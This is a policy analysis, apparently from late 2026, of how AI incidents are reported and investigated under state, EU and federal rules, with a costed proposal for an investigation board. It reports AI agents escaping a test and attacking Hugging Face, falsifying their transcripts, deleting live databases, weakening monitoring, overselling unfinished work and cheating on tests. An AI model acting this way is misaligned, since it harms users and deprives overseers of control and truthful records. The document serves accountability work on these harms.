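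Many agents would fall outside the high-risk rules. Gardhouse and her co-authors conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but that whether they are high-risk depends largely on their intended use. A coding agent like Replit's would probably not be high-risk, so a European customer whose database it deleted could not expect a report under Article 73.

### A death in a hospital

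Suppose a hospital buys an emergency triage tool from a software company that built it on a frontier developer's model. The developer updates the model. The tool then rates a man with chest pain as less urgent than it would have a week earlier, and he dies in the waiting room.

Under California's SB 53, nobody would have to report this. The hospital and the software company are not frontier developers. The model's developer is, but a single death is far below the catastrophic threshold, and a wrong rating is not obviously a "loss of control", which the act does not define. Even if the same update led to 60 deaths at different hospitals, the developer could argue that it had nothing to report, because the deaths might not count as a single incident and the model would not have built a weapon, committed anything resembling a crime or escaped control.

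The hospital could still file a report voluntarily. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where members of the public can do so confidentially. But the state doesn't have to review those reports and could not make the developer explain its update.

The result would be the same in New York from January 2027, because its definitions match California's. New York's 72-hour deadline would not apply, since nobody would have to report the event. The RAISE Act also states that a large developer may still argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. Here the developer could blame the software company's prompts, and the software company could blame the update.

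In the EU, emergency triage is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so once the postponed rules apply, the hospital would have to alert the software company immediately and then the national authority. The software company would have to report the death within ten days and look for the cause. It could examine its own prompts and logs, but it would need the developer's help to find out what had changed in the model. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, so the software company would at least have a contract to rely on.

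The national authority could demand the software company's records. If it could not get the information it needed about the model, it could ask the AI Office, which has up to 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. If the software company took all ten days to report and the AI Office took all 30 to reply, at least 40 days would have passed, and in 2025 Anthropic kept customers' logs for only 30 days by default. The six-month rule would require the hospital and the software company to keep their logs, but it does not apply to a developer that only supplied the model. An investigator could then see what the tool had sent to the model and received back, but the developer's own record of the request might be gone.

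If similar patients died in Spain and Poland, the authorities in each country would open separate cases. They would have to notify the Commission of each serious incident, so someone could in principle spot the pattern. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the system will work as well for agents. They argue that dividing enforcement between national authorities and the AI Office makes it unclear who is responsible and could delay intervention, and that governments struggle to pay for the technical expertise required.

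Older rules on medical devices may cover part of the gap if the triage tool counts as a device. An American hospital must report a death linked to a device to the Food and Drug Administration within ten working days. In the EU, the device's manufacturer has ten days to report a death, and these reports largely replace the ones the AI Act would otherwise require. But these rules require reports from the hospital and the manufacturer, so they may not cover the developer of the model inside the tool.

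### What Washington asks for

In federal guidance issued in October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA ask for much better evidence than the state laws do. They want developers to keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, reconstruct what their agents did, look for root causes and write a report afterwards. They also want stronger controls in place before a system resumes operation. This addresses a real failure, since OpenAI had resumed testing just days before the Hugging Face attack.

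According to Hoefer, the guidance also covers control near misses, which it defines as events that did not become control incidents but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. It sets up channels for sharing these cases with the three agencies. No casualty or damage threshold applies. The message board that OpenAI's staff noticed in May would probably have qualified as a near miss.

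All of this is voluntary, and it concerns the training and evaluation of advanced agents. It would not cover the triage tool.

In October the White House task force used stronger language, telling developers to report any incident with one of their models at once and to repair the damage promptly. A company could ignore this demand without breaking any law, but it might comply to protect its government contracts or avoid a public quarrel with the president. An investigator might therefore hear only from companies that value their relationship with the administration.

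State law could give federal guidance some legal force. California and New York may each designate a federal guidance document if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to their own. A developer could then choose to follow the guidance instead of the state's reporting rule, and a developer that made that choice would violate state law if it failed to meet the guidance. It is unclear whether the October document would qualify, because its definitions and purpose differ from those in the two acts.

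Rules for AI are commonly weak on preserving evidence after a shutdown. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Seven contained binding requirements on stopping a system, and none fully specified what to preserve or when operation could resume. Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence that a decision to stop would be based on.

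### Two bills in Congress

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, members of Congress introduced two bills on frontier models. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require every company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

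The bill's definition is much wider than California's. Unauthorised access to weights, deception of the developer outside a test designed to elicit it, and loss of control would all count even if they caused no injury. An escape from a test environment would probably qualify as loss of control, so under the bill OpenAI could have had to file a federal report before its agents reached Hugging Face.

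However, the bill requires as little information in a report as the state laws do and leaves the rest to later regulation. It would give the department no power to subpoena documents or witnesses. The department would learn of more incidents than California does but have no better means of explaining them. The bill would also override the states' rules on reporting by frontier developers but leave states free to regulate deployers. A state could still require the hospital or the software company to report the death, which neither California's act nor New York's does now.

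The AI Kill Switch Act is mainly about stopping dangerous systems. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. It would also let the secretary of homeland security order a developer to do so if a system could cause catastrophic harm.

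An official with that power would need reliable evidence quickly. In June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, saying there was a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Perez notes that the government disclosed no specific national-security finding and that Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. Outsiders had little basis for deciding who was right.

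Neither bill had changed the law by the end of November. Separate bills would create a board to investigate incidents.

### Should candid reports be protected?

Fear of lawsuits can make companies' incident reports less candid. According to Hoefer, GovAI's 2026 paper on reporting regimes recommends that these regimes cover near misses and encourage candid, early reports. One way to encourage candor is to promise that nobody will use the report against the company.

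Aviation has long protected people who report safety problems. In the United States, pilots, controllers and others can send confidential reports of unsafe events to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the FAA. NASA's role matters because it receives the reports but does not punish pilots. A 2014 EU regulation similarly restricts the use of safety reports to assign blame, except in cases of wilful misconduct or gross negligence.

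The comparison with NASA's programme supports less protection than AI companies might want. The programme mainly shields individuals who could lose their licence over a mistake, and it excludes accidents and crimes. An AI developer, by contrast, is a company with lawyers and may be reporting an event that has already injured someone. Immunity for the company would not necessarily help an engineer who fears being fired for telling the truth.

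The strongest objection to protecting reports is that it could take evidence away from people who need it. The dead man's family might learn from a report that the developer knew its update had made ratings worse. If the report were secret and inadmissible, they would have to prove this from other evidence, and the developer might put its frankest analysis in the report because it would be protected there. A blanket ban on using reports in court could also have stopped prosecutors from using the false report that Cruise accepted a criminal fine for submitting.

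A 2022 federal law on cyber incidents, for which CISA has been writing rules, keeps a company's required report out of court and out of the exchange of evidence before trial, but does not protect records the company would have had anyway. In the hospital case, such a rule would let the family obtain the logs, test results and emails, but not the report that explained them. The NTSB makes a similar separation between its factual reports and its finding of probable cause.

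California and New York exempt incident reports from public records laws, so victims and researchers cannot read them. But neither act shields developers by barring the reports' use in enforcement or in court, and New York's office must consider sending them to the attorney general, who can sue the developer. The White House task force's reported advice to limit regulatory liability would not help developers much, because it would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs.

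The effect of legal protection on AI companies' reporting is unknown. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed serious incidents in 2026 without any immunity, which weakens the claim that companies will stay silent unless the law protects them. But Anthropic's first account of its models' intrusions was incomplete, and KQED pointed out in July that other developers' silence did not mean they had nothing to disclose.

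Protection is easiest to justify for near misses, because no victim needs the evidence and investigators would otherwise hear very little. Where someone has been hurt, the 2022 law's approach is easier to defend than full immunity, as long as it excludes false reports and does not excuse a company from telling the people affected.

### Reports that stop at the border

A developer can release the same model worldwide on the same day, but reports about it go to a state office in California or New York, a national authority in Europe, or nobody. SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to tell California about the Services Australia breach, because nobody was hurt. Even if it had, the act does not authorize California to forward reports to foreign governments. New York can send reports to "other governmental entities", which might include foreign governments.

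The EU has a clearer route. National authorities must pass serious incidents on to the Commission, and the Act allows confidential information to go to regulators in other countries that have agreed to protect it. Such agreements take time to negotiate. Governments also have reason to be cautious, because an early report may describe an unfixed weakness that a foreign intelligence service could use.

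Differing definitions of a reportable incident would hinder information sharing even between friendly governments. A single death from a triage error would be a serious incident in France but would fall outside both California's SB 53 and the federal guidance. If each regulator shared only what its own law made reportable, the French authority could warn California about such a death, but California would not warn France about a similar one.

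Aviation handles cross-border investigations largely by treaty. Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the country where a plane crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries where the aircraft was designed, built, registered and operated can each send a representative. This is how the NTSB assists with foreign cases. If Australia had opened a similar inquiry into OpenAI's agent, no such treaty would have given it an American counterpart with the right to collect the company's transcripts.

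## Bills for an AI investigation board

A state office that receives a developer's incident report can learn little beyond what the developer chose to tell it. In 2026, Senator Ed Markey, Senator Mark Warner, and a bipartisan group of House members each proposed a bill to create a federal board for AI. Only Markey's board would clearly have the power to investigate. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, the Institute for Law & AI researchers who pointed out the gap after the Hugging Face attack, have also outlined what such a board should be able to do.

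### Markey's board

Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act on 24 September, the day after Australia's prime minister disclosed the Services Australia breach. Markey argued that the public was learning about AI-enabled attacks "piecemeal" because companies have little incentive to disclose their failures.

As with the NTSB, the president would appoint five members and the Senate would confirm them for five-year terms. No more than three could come from one party. According to Johnson, the board's staff would include engineers, malware analysts and digital forensics experts. They could trace a break-in but might struggle to explain why an agent attempted it. Anthropic had to run experiments on copies of its model to learn that its first explanation was wrong, so the board would also need staff who can design such experiments.

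The board could subpoena witnesses, so it could have asked OpenAI's employees why the company resumed testing on 7 July, a question METR's team had agreed not to examine. Investigators would also need the transcripts and a way to run the model. Subpoena powers usually extend to documents, but a developer could argue that they don't require it to let outsiders experiment on its model. Congress could prevent that argument by writing a right to run such experiments into the statute.

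Under the bill, the board would review only hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure, meaning systems so vital that their failure would seriously damage the country's security, economy or public health. Some of the incidents that preceded the bill might not qualify. Services Australia belongs to a foreign government. Anthropic's model sent visa applications to a federal website, but submitting a form may not count as a hack. Hugging Face is a private company that hosts more than a million AI models, as Klonick (2026) notes in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, and lawyers could argue either way about whether that makes it critical infrastructure.

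Two other provisions might allow the board to investigate. It could examine systemic weaknesses in the AI supply chain, which might well include a platform from which thousands of companies download models. It could also investigate near misses, which the bill limits to "narrowly averted" unauthorised hacks by agents. But without a duty to report, the board would learn mainly of near misses that companies were willing to admit. OpenAI's staff saw an agent using an unauthorised message board in May, and no outsider heard of it until months later.

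The board could also look for gaps in federal oversight, much as the NTSB has faulted the FAA. This would be awkward because the board would coordinate with the secretary of commerce, whose department includes NIST and its AI testing centre. Congress moved the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation in 1974 to avoid this kind of problem.

Finally, the board would work separately from regulators and would not assign legal fault or liability. That alone would not keep its reports out of court. A separate statutory provision bars the use of NTSB reports in damages suits, but Johnson mentions no equivalent in describing Markey's bill. Another bill, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, as Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions,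 lawmakers say*. If both bills passed, an engineer could reasonably worry that a frank answer to the board would help a prosecutor.

### The House bill

On 18 November, DiMolfetta reported on a bipartisan House bill for a cyber and AI review board, which he linked to a series of technology outages. Its sponsors also want safeguards for the AI agents that federal agencies use, and closer coordination between CISA and technology providers.

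The summary above his article mentions neither the board's members nor subpoenas. Those two points would largely determine whether the board improved on the Cyber Safety Review Board, whose part-time members could not compel anyone to give evidence. The link to outages is promising, though, because a board that could examine software failures as well as attacks could investigate many accidents that Markey's board could not.

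### Warner's board

Warner had wanted the Cyber Safety Review Board back, but the Artificial Intelligence Risk Board he proposed in July 2026 would do a different job. Under the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), the new board would determine which capabilities make a model a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. It would also write best practices on matters such as cybersecurity and the risk from a developer's own employees. It would have no power to investigate incidents or demand evidence.

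The board would sit inside NIST. The heads of NIST, CISA, the NSA, and the Commerce and Treasury departments would each choose at least one member. The commerce secretary would add outside experts, some of whom would work for AI developers. Members would have to disclose their financial ties and stay out of decisions that would directly and materially benefit them or their employers.

Two other parts of the bill would be more useful to an investigator. A developer would have to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. A developer that failed to do so would have seven days to withdraw the model and hand over access, or face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. The penalty is oddly drafted, because it counts the days on which the model is available without NSA security guidance, which the bill elsewhere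 calls voluntary.

If the NSA kept a working copy of each model, investigators could rerun an old version even after its developer had withdrawn it. However, the bill provides this access for testing before release and does not mention accident investigators. Its definition of a frontier model also leaves unclear whether an update counts as a new model. If updates do not count, the NSA's copy could soon differ from the version customers use.

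The bill would also have NIST set up a public database of AI incidents within a year. Companies, public bodies, researchers and civil society groups could submit confirmed or suspected cases. A "safety incident" would be any event that materially increases the risk that an AI system endangers life, health, property or the environment, even if nobody was hurt. NIST would link reports of the same incident under one identifier and decide whether the cause lay in the system, its deployment or the way people operated it.

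These are questions an investigator would ask, but NIST would have to answer them from published reports and information people volunteered. The bill would also require NIST to consult the developer or provider before publishing anything about a safety incident, but would not require it to consult the people who reported the incident.

### Arnold and Llerena's design

Arnold and Llerena described their proposed investigator in the Guardian on 8 September, about two weeks before Markey introduced his bill. Common Dreams quotes their proposal at length. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, has the staff and resources to examine the AI systems involved, and can bring in outside experts such as METR.

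They also suggest limits to protect developers. An investigation could open only after a clear trigger and would cover only the incident that prompted it. The law could protect certain confidential information. One agency would investigate and have priority over others, so a company would not have to answer the same questions several times.

Their article is an outline, and the passages that Common Dreams quotes do not define the triggers. At a later panel discussion reported by LawAI, his institute, Arnold called for mandatory incident reports and more visibility into how developers use their models internally. Mandatory reports would address the weakness in Markey's clause on near misses.

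### Two incidents, three designs

The published summary of the House bill is too short for a detailed comparison, so the table covers the other three proposals. "None reported" means that Johnson's account of Markey's bill mentions no such provision.

| | Markey | Warner | Arnold and Llerena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Agent-led hacks affecting federal systems or critical infrastructure, and near misses | None for the board; the database accepts voluntary reports | Serious incidents that meet a clear trigger |
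| Power to compel | Subpoenas for witnesses | None after an incident | Documents and testimony |
| Reach to deployers | Probably, if their agent carried out the hack | They can submit reports | Depends on the trigger |
| Access to models | None reported | The NSA gets weights before release | Staff and resources to examine the systems |
| Publication | None reported | Anonymised public database | Implied by the NTSB model |
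| Duty on others to respond | None reported | None to the board's advice | None proposed |
| Budget | None reported | No sum set aside for the board | "Resources", with no figure |
| Agent escapes a developer's test | Perhaps | Database only | Yes |
| Failure repeated at many small deployers | Probably not | Database only | Depends on the trigger |

Markey wrote his bill with escapes like the attack on Hugging Face in mind, but to investigate that attack as the first kind of incident, his board would have to show that it affected critical infrastructure or fell under the supply-chain clause. A company could challenge that finding in court to delay the inquiry. Congress could avoid this problem by adopting the federal guidance's definition of a control incident, which depends on what the agent did and not on whose computers it reached.

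Warner's board would not investigate the attack, but his database could record it if OpenAI, Hugging Face or a researcher submitted a report. The NSA would have had GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the unreleased research model behind most of the agents. Arnold and Llerena's investigator would almost certainly investigate, since they designed it in response to the attack.

The second test is harder. Suppose 200 small hospitals use the triage tool from the earlier example, and each sees 1,000 patients with chest pain a year. At each hospital, the tool wrongly rates one of these patients a year as less urgent. After the developer updates the model behind it, the tool does this to two. A doctor at one hospital would see one extra mistake in a year and could easily attribute it to chance. Across all 200 hospitals, the annual total would rise from about 200 to 400. If the mistakes were independent, chance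 alone would normally move that total by only about 14 in either direction, so anyone with the combined figures could see that something had changed.

Hospitals may count as critical infrastructure, but nobody hacked them, so Markey's board would probably have to turn the case down. It could try to treat the update as a systemic weakness in the AI supply chain, but in cybersecurity a vulnerability usually means a weakness that an attacker can exploit.

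Warner's database suits this case better than his board does. The bill gives priority to widely used systems and those in critical infrastructure, and NIST could notice that many reports concerned the same tool. But a hospital that saw one extra mistake would have little reason to submit a report, and NIST could not ask the other 199 hospitals for their figures.

Arnold and Llerena's rule that an investigation must stay within one incident protects developers from open-ended searches through their records, but it could hinder investigations of repeated failures. If each wrong rating counts as a separate incident, none may be serious enough to trigger an investigation, and investigators who did open a case might have no right to compare it with the others. METR's team faced a similar limit at OpenAI. A better trigger would treat similar failures of the same model as one incident and add up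 their harm.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that sweeping requirements for an incident database would burden developers and deployers and collect unnecessary information, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*. His objection is reasonable for a small hospital with no AI engineers. Investigators could ask the developer and the tool's maker for detailed records and ask each hospital only for dates, ratings and outcomes.

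### Would a board duplicate existing agencies?

At a House subcommittee hearing on 2 December, members indicated that current law might already offer suitable ways to deal with AI-driven attacks (White, *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*). Republicans complained that federal agencies were not enforcing existing laws (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*).

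Many federal bodies have an interest in AI incidents, including the FBI, CISA, NIST's testing centre and the White House task force, whose chair, Jay Clayton, is also director of national intelligence (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*). The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security emergency powers, which it would use in consultation with Clayton and the commerce secretary (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

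None of these bodies publishes independent findings on why an AI system failed. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure in July, The National (2026) could not establish whether the White House or the federal cybersecurity agencies had been among those notified, and the FBI declined to comment. A coalition of AI policy and safety leaders then asked the administration to open an independent investigation with outside auditors, as MacKenzie reported in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*. They probably would not have needed to ask if an agency already had that job. Better enforcement would not fill this gap, because prosecutors have no reason to explain a failure that broke no law.

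The objection is stronger for products that already have a capable regulator. NHTSA knows more about automated cars than a new board would, and the Food and Drug Administration knows more about medical devices. If the board had priority in every case, as Arnold and Llerena's outline might allow, it could displace the people best able to investigate. The board could instead join such cases only when the fault seems to lie in a general-purpose model that other industries also use.

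Criminal cases need a separate rule. The NTSB hands the lead to the FBI when a crash turns out to be a crime. An AI agent's break-in to a computer system would look like a crime from the start, so a board that copied the NTSB's rule might lose its most important cases to the FBI. Congress would have to let the board and the FBI investigate in parallel and decide what the board could share with prosecutors.

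### Secrets and political control

A board that collected model weights, training methods and working attack code would attract spies, and promises of confidentiality would not keep hackers out. In October, Nextgov reported a leak at the Department of Homeland Security that exposed employees' contact details and sensitive job information.

Arnold and Llerena propose legal protection for certain confidential material. FAS, a science policy organisation, has proposed similar protection in a reporting hub, where only government agencies could see sensitive specifications of AI systems. Both proposals limit who may read the evidence, but collecting less of it is safer. Investigators could examine model weights at the developer's offices and take away only their results. Warner's bill is riskier than an investigation board would be, because it would give the NSA access to every new frontier model,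 not just those involved in an incident.

Secrecy also makes political interference harder to spot. Under Warner's bill, the commerce secretary would appoint the outside experts, decide when the board could meet in private, and judge whether a member should be barred from classified information. A barred member would lose their seat, so a secretary could remove an inconvenient expert without giving the public a reason.

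Fixed terms and a limit on how many members can belong to one party would protect the members of Markey's board better than those of the Cyber Safety Review Board. That board had neither protection, and DHS dismissed all its members in a day. A president could still leave seats empty, and fixed terms help only as far as the courts let Congress restrict the president's power to dismiss officials. The risk of political control is a good reason to require the board to publish its reports and its members' votes, but a weak reason to have no board, since the alternative is to rely on inquiries that the developers themselves permit.

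### Scarce experts and uncertain causes

The people who best understand frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them. The Washington Times (2024) observed that conflicts of interest would be hard to eliminate on the Cyber Safety Review Board because cybersecurity experts move between government and the private sector. AI has a smaller pool of experts, and Warner's bill would shrink it further by requiring every member of the proposed board to obtain a security clearance.

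Arnold and Llerena propose that the board borrow experts from groups such as METR. This would help, but METR's other work depends on the goodwill of the companies it would be examining. The board would need some experts of its own, at least to notice when a contractor had failed to ask an obvious question.

A more basic objection is that investigators may be unable to find the cause. OpenAI and Anthropic both revised their first explanations of their models' intrusions. Klonick argues that self-serving hype about the attack steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. An official report could give a mistaken theory more authority than a company's blog post would.

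But those first explanations came from the companies, and later work corrected them. An investigator can also be useful without finding the root cause. The Cyber Safety Review Board never learned how hackers had stolen Microsoft's key, but it still exposed the company's mistakes. After the Hugging Face attack, a board could have established who saw the warnings and why testing resumed, even if it could not explain the model's behavior. It should state its confidence in each finding separately, so that doubts about what caused the model's behavior do not weaken well-documented findings about the company's decisions.

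### Prospects in Congress

None of the three bills had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then will lapse.

Markey's bill has little chance of passing before that date because it is a Democratic bill in a Senate that Republicans control. He does sit on the Commerce Committee, according to his press release on Targeted News Service, so he can argue for it there. Warner's bill faces the same obstacle, and its published text still has blanks for its number and committee. The House bill has support from both parties, but its sponsors left only about six weeks to pass it, so its best hope is probably a new version next year.

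Some Republicans do want new rules. Hawley called for AI regulation at a hearing on 30 September, which put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). His liability bill with Murphy would give companies a reason to be careful but would not create an investigator.

A broader bill may be a better way to create an investigation board. In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on bipartisan AI safety legislation, according to a Semafor report cited in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Thune leads the Senate's Republicans and Cruz chairs the Commerce Committee, so their bill would reach a vote much more easily. It is unclear whether the bill would include a board.

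House Democrats signalled in December that they plan to investigate AI firms themselves, Johnson reported. A congressional committee could start sooner than a new agency, which would have to wait for members, staff and money. Even under Warner's more modest plan, the board would have up to 120 days to hold its first meeting, and NIST would have a year to open the database.

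## How many incidents a board could investigate

Anyone budgeting for an AI investigation board would have to guess its caseload, because nobody knows how many AI incidents happen in a year. Several organisations publish counts, but they count different things, and none comes close to a national total.

### What the existing counts cover

The AI Incident Database, a public archive built mainly from press reports, had numbered its entries up to 1633 by early September 2026. That figure is a running total, not an annual rate. A single entry can cover many reports of the same event, such as the 27 about a robot that killed a worker at a German Volkswagen plant. The archive is useful for finding precedents, but it includes only failures that somebody wrote about, and the press rarely covers errors such as a bad answer from an insurer's chatbot.

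The OECD's incident monitor uses AI to generate entries from news coverage, so more coverage can produce more entries even if the number of failures stays the same. Automation also introduces errors. For example, the monitor's entry on Replit includes "permanent data loss", although the customer recovered his records.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention, whether or not this caused harm. METR began the list for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR found 18 of the cases in its own tests and 24 in public documents, and companies in the study shared the other two anonymously.

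The 44 incidents are a selection. In its own tests alone, METR found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, and it listed only the most interesting. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from reports that Anthropic publishes about its models and three from an OpenAI blog post, so a company that writes openly about its failures looks worse on this list than one that doesn't. METR cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves. No agent in the 44 incidents effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs. That helps investigators, but it may not last, since some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July falsified parts of their transcripts.

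*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examines ordinary use instead of known failures. Its researchers graded 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, drawn from the public dataset SWE-chat and from their internal traffic. In 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions, they found a severe case of an agent weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission. In 1.8% of sessions, an agent severely oversold its work, for example by declaring an unfinished task complete. At the 1.9% rate, a firm whose programmers ran 1,000 sessions a year would have about 19 severe cases of weakened oversight. Most would probably do no damage, and none would appear in a database of press reports.

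Reporting laws have not produced any incident totals yet. California's first total could well be zero, since even the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold.

### From incidents to investigators

A simple formula turns these unknowns into a number of jobs:

*Investigators needed = deployers × reportable incidents per deployer per year × share investigated × working days per case ÷ working days per investigator per year*

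Britain's rail and air accident investigators offer a guide to the share of incidents a board could fully investigate. In 2025, each fully investigated about 3% of the incidents reported to it. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) received 488 notifications, made preliminary examinations of 54 and fully investigated 16, according to RAIB's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026). The Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) received 783 notifications, opened 24 formal or field investigations, handled another 56 by correspondence and treated 131 as "record only" cases.

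Working days per case are harder to estimate. METR's three investigators spent six days each at OpenAI, or 18 working days between them. They published four weeks after they started, so the total would be about 60 if all three worked full time throughout. The inquiry was narrow, and OpenAI's staff did some of the work by assembling the data.

If each of the NTSB's 416 employees works 200 days a year, the agency has about 64 staff days for each new domestic case, or 48 if foreign cases count equally. These averages include the time of lawyers and accountants, and most cases get far less.

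At the other extreme, England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) carries out a small number of national inquiries. According to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2024/25* (2025), HSSIB had an average of 44.6 full-time equivalent staff and published 19 reports. That comes to about 470 staff days per report, though some staff run training courses.

The inputs below are hypothetical. The light year assumes a law that defines incidents narrowly and covers only deployers whose AI could do serious damage. The heavy year assumes a law that defines incidents broadly and covers a million deployers.

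| | Light year | Heavy year |
|---|---|---|
| Deployers covered | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Reportable incidents per deployer per year | 0.005 (one per 200 deployers) | 0.1 (one per ten deployers) |
| *Reports received* | *1,000* | *100,000* |
| Share investigated | 3% | 3% |
| *Cases investigated* | *30* | *3,000* |
| Working days per case | 60 | 120 |
| Working days per investigator | 200 | 200 |
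| **Investigators needed** | **9** | **1,800** |

Nine investigators would be easy to pay for, but two cases the size of the Hugging Face attack could occupy six of them if both happened in the same month. The heavy year would require more than four times the NTSB's staff.

The board's workload is proportional to the number of deployers, the incident rate, the share investigated and the days per case, so the input that could vary most matters most. Between the two years, the number of deployers rises fivefold and the days per case double, but the rate of reportable incidents rises twentyfold. Even that range may be too narrow, since the rate might be close to zero under California's definition. If a law instead counted every severe case of a coding agent weakening its oversight, the firm with 1,000 sessions would file 19 reports a year, 190 times the heavy-year rate. Congress would therefore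 affect the board's workload more by defining an incident than by deciding how thorough each investigation should be.

In practice, Congress would probably fix the budget, and the board would have to adjust the share of reports it investigates. With 45 investigators, it could complete 75 cases in the heavy year, fewer than one for every 1,300 reports. The formula also leaves out the staff needed to choose those cases. At 15 minutes per report, reading all 100,000 would take about 16 people a full year.

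### Many reports, one fault

These figures count every report as a separate event, but thousands of deployers use models from the same few developers. Investigators need to explain a fault in a model only once, however many incidents it causes. In the example of the triage tool used by 200 hospitals, the 200 extra mistakes after the model's update could lead to 200 reports but would need only one investigation.

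Suppose that 80% of the heavy year's reports came from 40 faults in widely used models. Investigating each fault might take 400 working days, because the staff would have to run the model many times and visit several deployers. The 40 inquiries would need 80 investigators. If the board treated the other 20,000 reports as before, investigating 3% of them at 120 days each, it would need another 360 investigators. The table shows how the total changes with the percentage of reports that have a shared cause.

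| Reports that come from 40 shared faults | Investigators for the shared faults | Investigators for the other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| 50% | 80 | 900 | 980 |
| 80% | 80 | 360 | 440 |
| 95% | 80 | 90 | 170 |

At 80%, the board would need about a quarter of the original staff, and its work would account for about 80,600 reports, compared with 3,000 if it investigated each event separately. More than four-fifths of the investigators would work on incidents with nothing in common.

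The saving depends on recognising which reports belong together before investigating them. To do this, the board would need the model version, the tools involved and a description of what the system did, in a standard format. California's form requires a short description, but not the model version or the tools. A developer with its customers' logs could see the pattern sooner, but it would have an incentive to describe a fault in its model as a series of unrelated customer mistakes.

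A group of similar reports may also include some with a different cause. Investigators could test this by checking a random sample. If the suspected fault explained all 20 reports sampled from a group of 2,000, they could be 95% confident that it explained at least 86% of the group. To be equally confident that it explained at least 95%, they would need to check 59 reports and find no exceptions. These checks take much less work than full investigations, but each one requires some evidence from the deployer.

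### When the deployer's set-up is at fault

Grouping incidents by model works badly when the cause lies in a deployer's scaffolding, tools or instructions. Replit's agent and the Cursor agent at PocketOS both ran on Claude models, and both deleted a live database. A board that grouped the two together might spend 400 days investigating Claude and overlook Replit's shared database and the way PocketOS's hosting company handled deletions.

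Identical behaviour can also have different causes within one company. Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses, which the company traced to a software release, but one car in Austin did so after a remote assistant wrongly indicated that the bus had no active signals. Grouping the reports by what the cars did would have combined a software fault with a human mistake.

Many incidents have both local and shared causes. When the UK AI Security Institute's test agents acted against real organisations, the institute had misconfigured some of their prompts, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. But in some runs the agents went beyond their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended. Better prompts would probably have prevented some but not all of this. Cases like these don't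 fit neatly into either column of the table, and they cost more to investigate because investigators need evidence from both the developer and the deployer.

Some faults outside the model are still shared. If the maker of the triage tool had written a bad prompt, all 200 hospitals would have been using it, and the board could group their reports by tool. Instructions that one hospital's staff wrote would affect only that hospital.

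Deployers can also make the same mistake independently. Replit and PocketOS both left live data where an agent could destroy it, and no single software update could fix that at every company. But a board could treat it as one national problem, investigate a few examples in depth and publish the lessons for other deployers. England's health investigator works in much the same way.

### How England chooses a few national inquiries

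Thousands of hospitals, family doctors' practices and other providers deliver care for England's National Health Service (NHS). Their staff record millions of patient safety incidents each year, and HSSIB's chief executive puts deaths from preventable errors at 10,000 to 12,000 a year. HSSIB, which began work in October 2023, can investigate only a tiny fraction of these incidents. Pulse reported an early plan for up to 30 investigations a year. HSSIB started nine in 2024/25. The following year it started 16 and published 16 reports with 20 safety recommendations, according to HSSIB (2026).

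HSSIB rates a possible investigation as minor, moderate or major on four criteria:

- **Potential harm:** how seriously the problem has harmed patients and staff, or could harm them
- **Scale:** whether it affects one place, a region or the whole country
- **Health inequalities:** how closely it is linked to known differences in health between groups
- **Potential to drive improvement:** whether an investigation would reveal something new and help to change care

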